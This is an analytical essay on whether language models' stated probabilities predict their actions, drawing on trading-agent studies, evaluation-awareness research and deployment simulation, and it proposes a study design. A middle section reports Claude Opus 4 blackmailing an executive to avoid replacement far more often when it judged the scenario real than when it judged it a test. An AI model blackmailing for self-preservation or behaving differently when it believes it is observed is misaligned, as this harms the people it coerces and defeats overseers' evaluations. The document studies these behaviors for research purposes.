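Claude gave the 0.72 score to a bet that the price of bitcoin would rise. It bought at about $108,000, planning to sell at $111,000 or, if the price fell, at $106,361. It then held the position through 443 consecutive calls. Just before the sale, the price was $142.50 below the target, and Claude still reported 0.72. If the score were the chance of reaching the target before the lower price, and the price moved up and down at random, the score should have risen from about 36% to 97%. Nof1 didn't define the score that way, and each prompt showed Claude its earlier score, so Claude may have copied the number. Either way, the 443 logged decisions contain much less information than 443 separate ones would.

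In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. The models made 2,916 trades over 57 days without human intervention. The prompt suggested that they calculate the true probability of an event before trading on it, and the researchers saved the models' full reasoning, which should often include a forecast made before the order. All six models lost between 16% and 31% of their money. As in the contract game, bad forecasts alone could explain these losses, so the losses don't show that the models acted against their beliefs.

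Whether a model traded at all depended heavily on the exchange. Grok 4.1 Fast made 129 trades on Kalshi but none during a month on Polymarket, a similar exchange where the agents had to find markets for themselves. In a three-day trial with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket. The markets on the two exchanges also differed, so the models' forecasts may explain part of this. But someone who knew only a model's probabilities probably could not have predicted how often it traded on each exchange.

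Raven-Agent, another trader on Polymarket, records a forecast before every order. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 59 of the agent's decisions to open a position. A fixed formula sets the stake at a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly criterion, subject to limits on risk, so the forecast and the trade agree by design. Their agreement isn't evidence about how a model would trade if it chose the stakes itself.

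Making the trades follow the forecasts didn't improve the forecasts. Their mean squared error was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from giving every contract a 50% chance. When Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions with a fixed $10 stake, the agent lost 10.7%. With stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price, it lost 55.5%, because the forecasts furthest from the market were often badly wrong. With its full set of rules, which rejected some trades and limited others, the agent gained 15.9%, but with so few trades, this could easily be luck.

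*Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) provides more favorable evidence. It has models split a large stock order into smaller ones over a period of time, and measures how concentrated each plan is by squaring the fraction of the order placed in each time slot and adding up the results. An order split evenly over ten slots scores 0.1, and an order placed all at once scores 1. For the same order, all three models made more concentrated plans when they reported more confidence, so differences between orders can't explain the relation. However, the same model reported the confidence and made the plan, so it could have made one fit the other.

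### How settings and prompts shape an agent's trades

The largest record comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents, all running the same Qwen3 model, traded their users' real cryptocurrency. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that the system called the agents 7.5 million times and each call had to end in a decision to buy, sell or observe. The logs link the prompt, the model's reasoning, its action and the result. A researcher could use such logs to compare decisions with probabilities elicited later.

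In tests before the launch, a sentence in the eighth paragraph of the prompt said that every trade costs 2.3% in fees. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, the share of reasoning that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. An agent can mention fees without acting on them, but at one stage of testing, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of the decisions not to trade. A quiz-style prompt about whether a token's price will rise leaves out the layout of the agent's real prompt, and that layout strongly influences what the agent considers.

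Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, add evidence from a second fleet of more than 500 agents, most of which traded simulated money at live prices. Users set each agent's risk tolerance on a five-point scale, and this setting influenced how much leverage the agent used, but market volatility did not. When the researchers sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by volatility, the median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile. A model's estimate of the chance of a large loss should rise with volatility, so that estimate could hardly have predicted leverage in this fleet.

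The developers also tried making agents calculate and state how far the price could move against them before they lost the position, an event called liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. The lack of a difference in position sizes contrasts with the diagnosis experiments, where putting a probability in the prompt changed the models' decisions, although the agents here stated a distance rather than a probability.

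Even a perfect measure of a model's beliefs might not predict every logged action, because the model may choose differently when given the same prompt again. Barton and colleagues saved 416 decision points and replayed them with several models. In 280 cases, they removed the option of not trading and ran each case three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction between runs in 35% of these cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The models may be more consistent in normal use, since a model that would otherwise have declined to trade has little basis for choosing one forced trade over another.

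### Whether models act differently when they recognize a test

Quiz-style prompts look like tests, and models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and colleagues investigated this ability systematically. It also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize tests of its alignment and often understood their purpose.

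*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. That is well short of perfect, and a typical layer would give a somewhat lower score. The probes may also pick up differences in style that don't affect the model's decisions.

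Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* compared how models behaved when they said a situation was real with how they behaved when they said it was a test. A model manages email for a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to replace it that day and is having an affair. Anthropic added to the prompt that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which.

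| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of 500 samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Neither | 13.8% | – |

Suppose a researcher asks such a model how likely it is to blackmail someone in this situation. If the model treats the question as part of a test and predicts its behavior in tests perfectly, it will answer 6.5%, which is one-eighth of the rate when it considers the situation real. It is less clear that this problem affects probabilities about the world, such as the probability that a patient is ill. A model has no clear reason to change that estimate when someone is testing it, though none of these studies measured whether it does.

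However, the model's remark that it is in a test may not be what changes its behavior. Anthropic notes that written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process behind an action. All 500 samples came from the same prompt, and the model's own output determined which group each sample fell into. A model already inclined against blackmail might write "this is an evaluation" to justify stopping. Noticing that the story is contrived could also lead to both the remark and more caution. Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting a statement that the scenario is a test, or that it is real, into the model's reasoning at random and comparing what the model does next.

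The notice also had a large effect. With the notice, based on the table, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in between 16% and 30% of all samples, depending on what it did in the samples where it stated neither. Without it, the model did so in 86% or 96%, depending on whether the prompt also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. So asking a model to assess its situation can change the behavior that the researcher wants to predict. The rates are out of date, since Anthropic has reported substantial progress on these tests in later models.

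### Predicting behavior from real conversations

Developers can avoid some of these problems by building tests from real use. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove the model's reply, and have a new model write a replacement. They use the share of replacements that contain an undesired behavior to forecast how common that behavior will be after release. They can then check the forecast against real traffic. OpenAI tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

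The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares the method with simpler forecasts for behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than assuming that the old model's rate would continue in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than a set of challenging prompts in 4 of 4. Both sets of comparisons are small. If the simulation and the old-rate assumption were equally good, the simulation would still be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time.

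Models also remarked on being evaluated about as often in the simulated conversations as in real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations. This suggests that real context removes many of the cues that make a test recognizable. A short quiz question keeps most of those cues, even if its facts come from a real case.

OpenAI's researchers predict behavior by sampling it, without asking for a probability. For a developer with access to the conversations, this is a serious alternative to eliciting probabilities. It forecasts how common a behavior will be, but not which conversations it will occur in. It also replaces only one reply in a conversation that an older model helped write. When an agent works for an hour, its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, so a new agent might never reach the point where the old one had to decide.

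### A study that would make the full comparison

Suppose a company runs an agent that maintains its customers' servers, and the agent sometimes deletes a folder without asking and sometimes asks first. Researchers could sample a few thousand points at which it faced this choice. For each one, people who don't know what the agent did would name the main uncertainty, such as whether the folder has a backup, so that the researchers can't choose a question to fit the action.

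They would then ask the same model for the probability that a backup exists, using two prompts. One would give a short summary of the case, as in a quiz. The other would use a copy of the agent's full history, cut off before the agent starts reasoning about the folder, because that reasoning may already contain the decision.

On part of the data, the researchers would fit a formula that predicts the logged action $a$, where 1 means deleting without asking:

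$$\log\frac{\Pr(a=1)}{\Pr(a=0)} = \alpha + \gamma \cdot x + \beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $x$ describes the case, including the size and age of the folder, and $p$ is the elicited probability. The baseline leaves out the last term, so it sees only the case. The researchers would test every version on cases that they had not used for fitting:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Case alone, against case plus the probability from the summary | What a quiz-style prompt adds to a prediction from the visible facts |
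| Probability from the summary, against probability from the full history | The effect of facts missing from the summary and of the agent's earlier work |
| Probability from the same model, against probability from another model | Information specific to this model, as opposed to what any capable model would infer |
| Case plus the full-history probability, against replaying the decision several times | The effect of everything else, such as other beliefs, preferences and instructions |

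Suppose the case alone predicts 80% of the held-out decisions, adding the probability from the summary raises this to 81%, and using the probability from the full history instead raises it to 88%. Suppose also that the most common choice in several replays matches the logged action 92% of the time. The quiz-style prompt would be almost useless for this agent, mainly because it leaves out the agent's context, but the model's belief about the backup would still matter a great deal. A third prompt, with all the facts from the history but none of the agent's own messages, could show whether the missing facts or the agent's earlier work made the difference.

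The held-out cases should come from different customers and later weeks, since decisions within one job resemble each other. In the trading logs, Barton and colleagues found that treating every position as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so 6,400 positions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Researchers can also be misled if they sample only the moments when the agent deleted something or asked about it, because they miss the times when it looked at a folder and left it alone. Barton and colleagues had this problem with trades and solved it by studying every hour in which an agent could have traded, which expanded one dataset from 916 positions to 104,780 market-hours. The log should also include actions that the agent proposed and other software blocked, because those are the agent's decisions too.

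Outcomes are often missing, and whether they are missing depends on the agent's action. If the agent asks first and the customer says no, nobody may ever check whether a backup existed. The main comparison doesn't need outcomes because it only involves predicting actions. The researchers do need them to measure calibration, or to test sufficiency by checking whether the action gives any information about the backup that the probability didn't. Customers' reactions can provide some of the missing information, though customers won't complain about a lost folder until they notice it's gone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find misbehavior from how users respond.

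Real histories contain private information, which limits who can run the study. Removing names and file contents may also remove details that the agent's decision depended on, which would make the full history look less useful than it is. The company could run the analysis internally and publish only totals, but outsiders couldn't check the result. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether outside groups could use public conversations instead. Public chats might work for ordinary questions and answers, but most don't include an agent's tool calls or access to a customer's server.

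Finally, the model that gives the probability must be the version that made the decision, with the same instructions and settings. Companies replace models every few months and edit prompts more often, so researchers who start from old logs may find that the model is no longer available. The DX Terminal Pro team kept the model, prompt template and sampling settings fixed for all 21 days, which shows that a company can do this for a limited period. Eliciting the probabilities within hours of each decision would be safer, and would also keep a model with web access from looking up what happened next.
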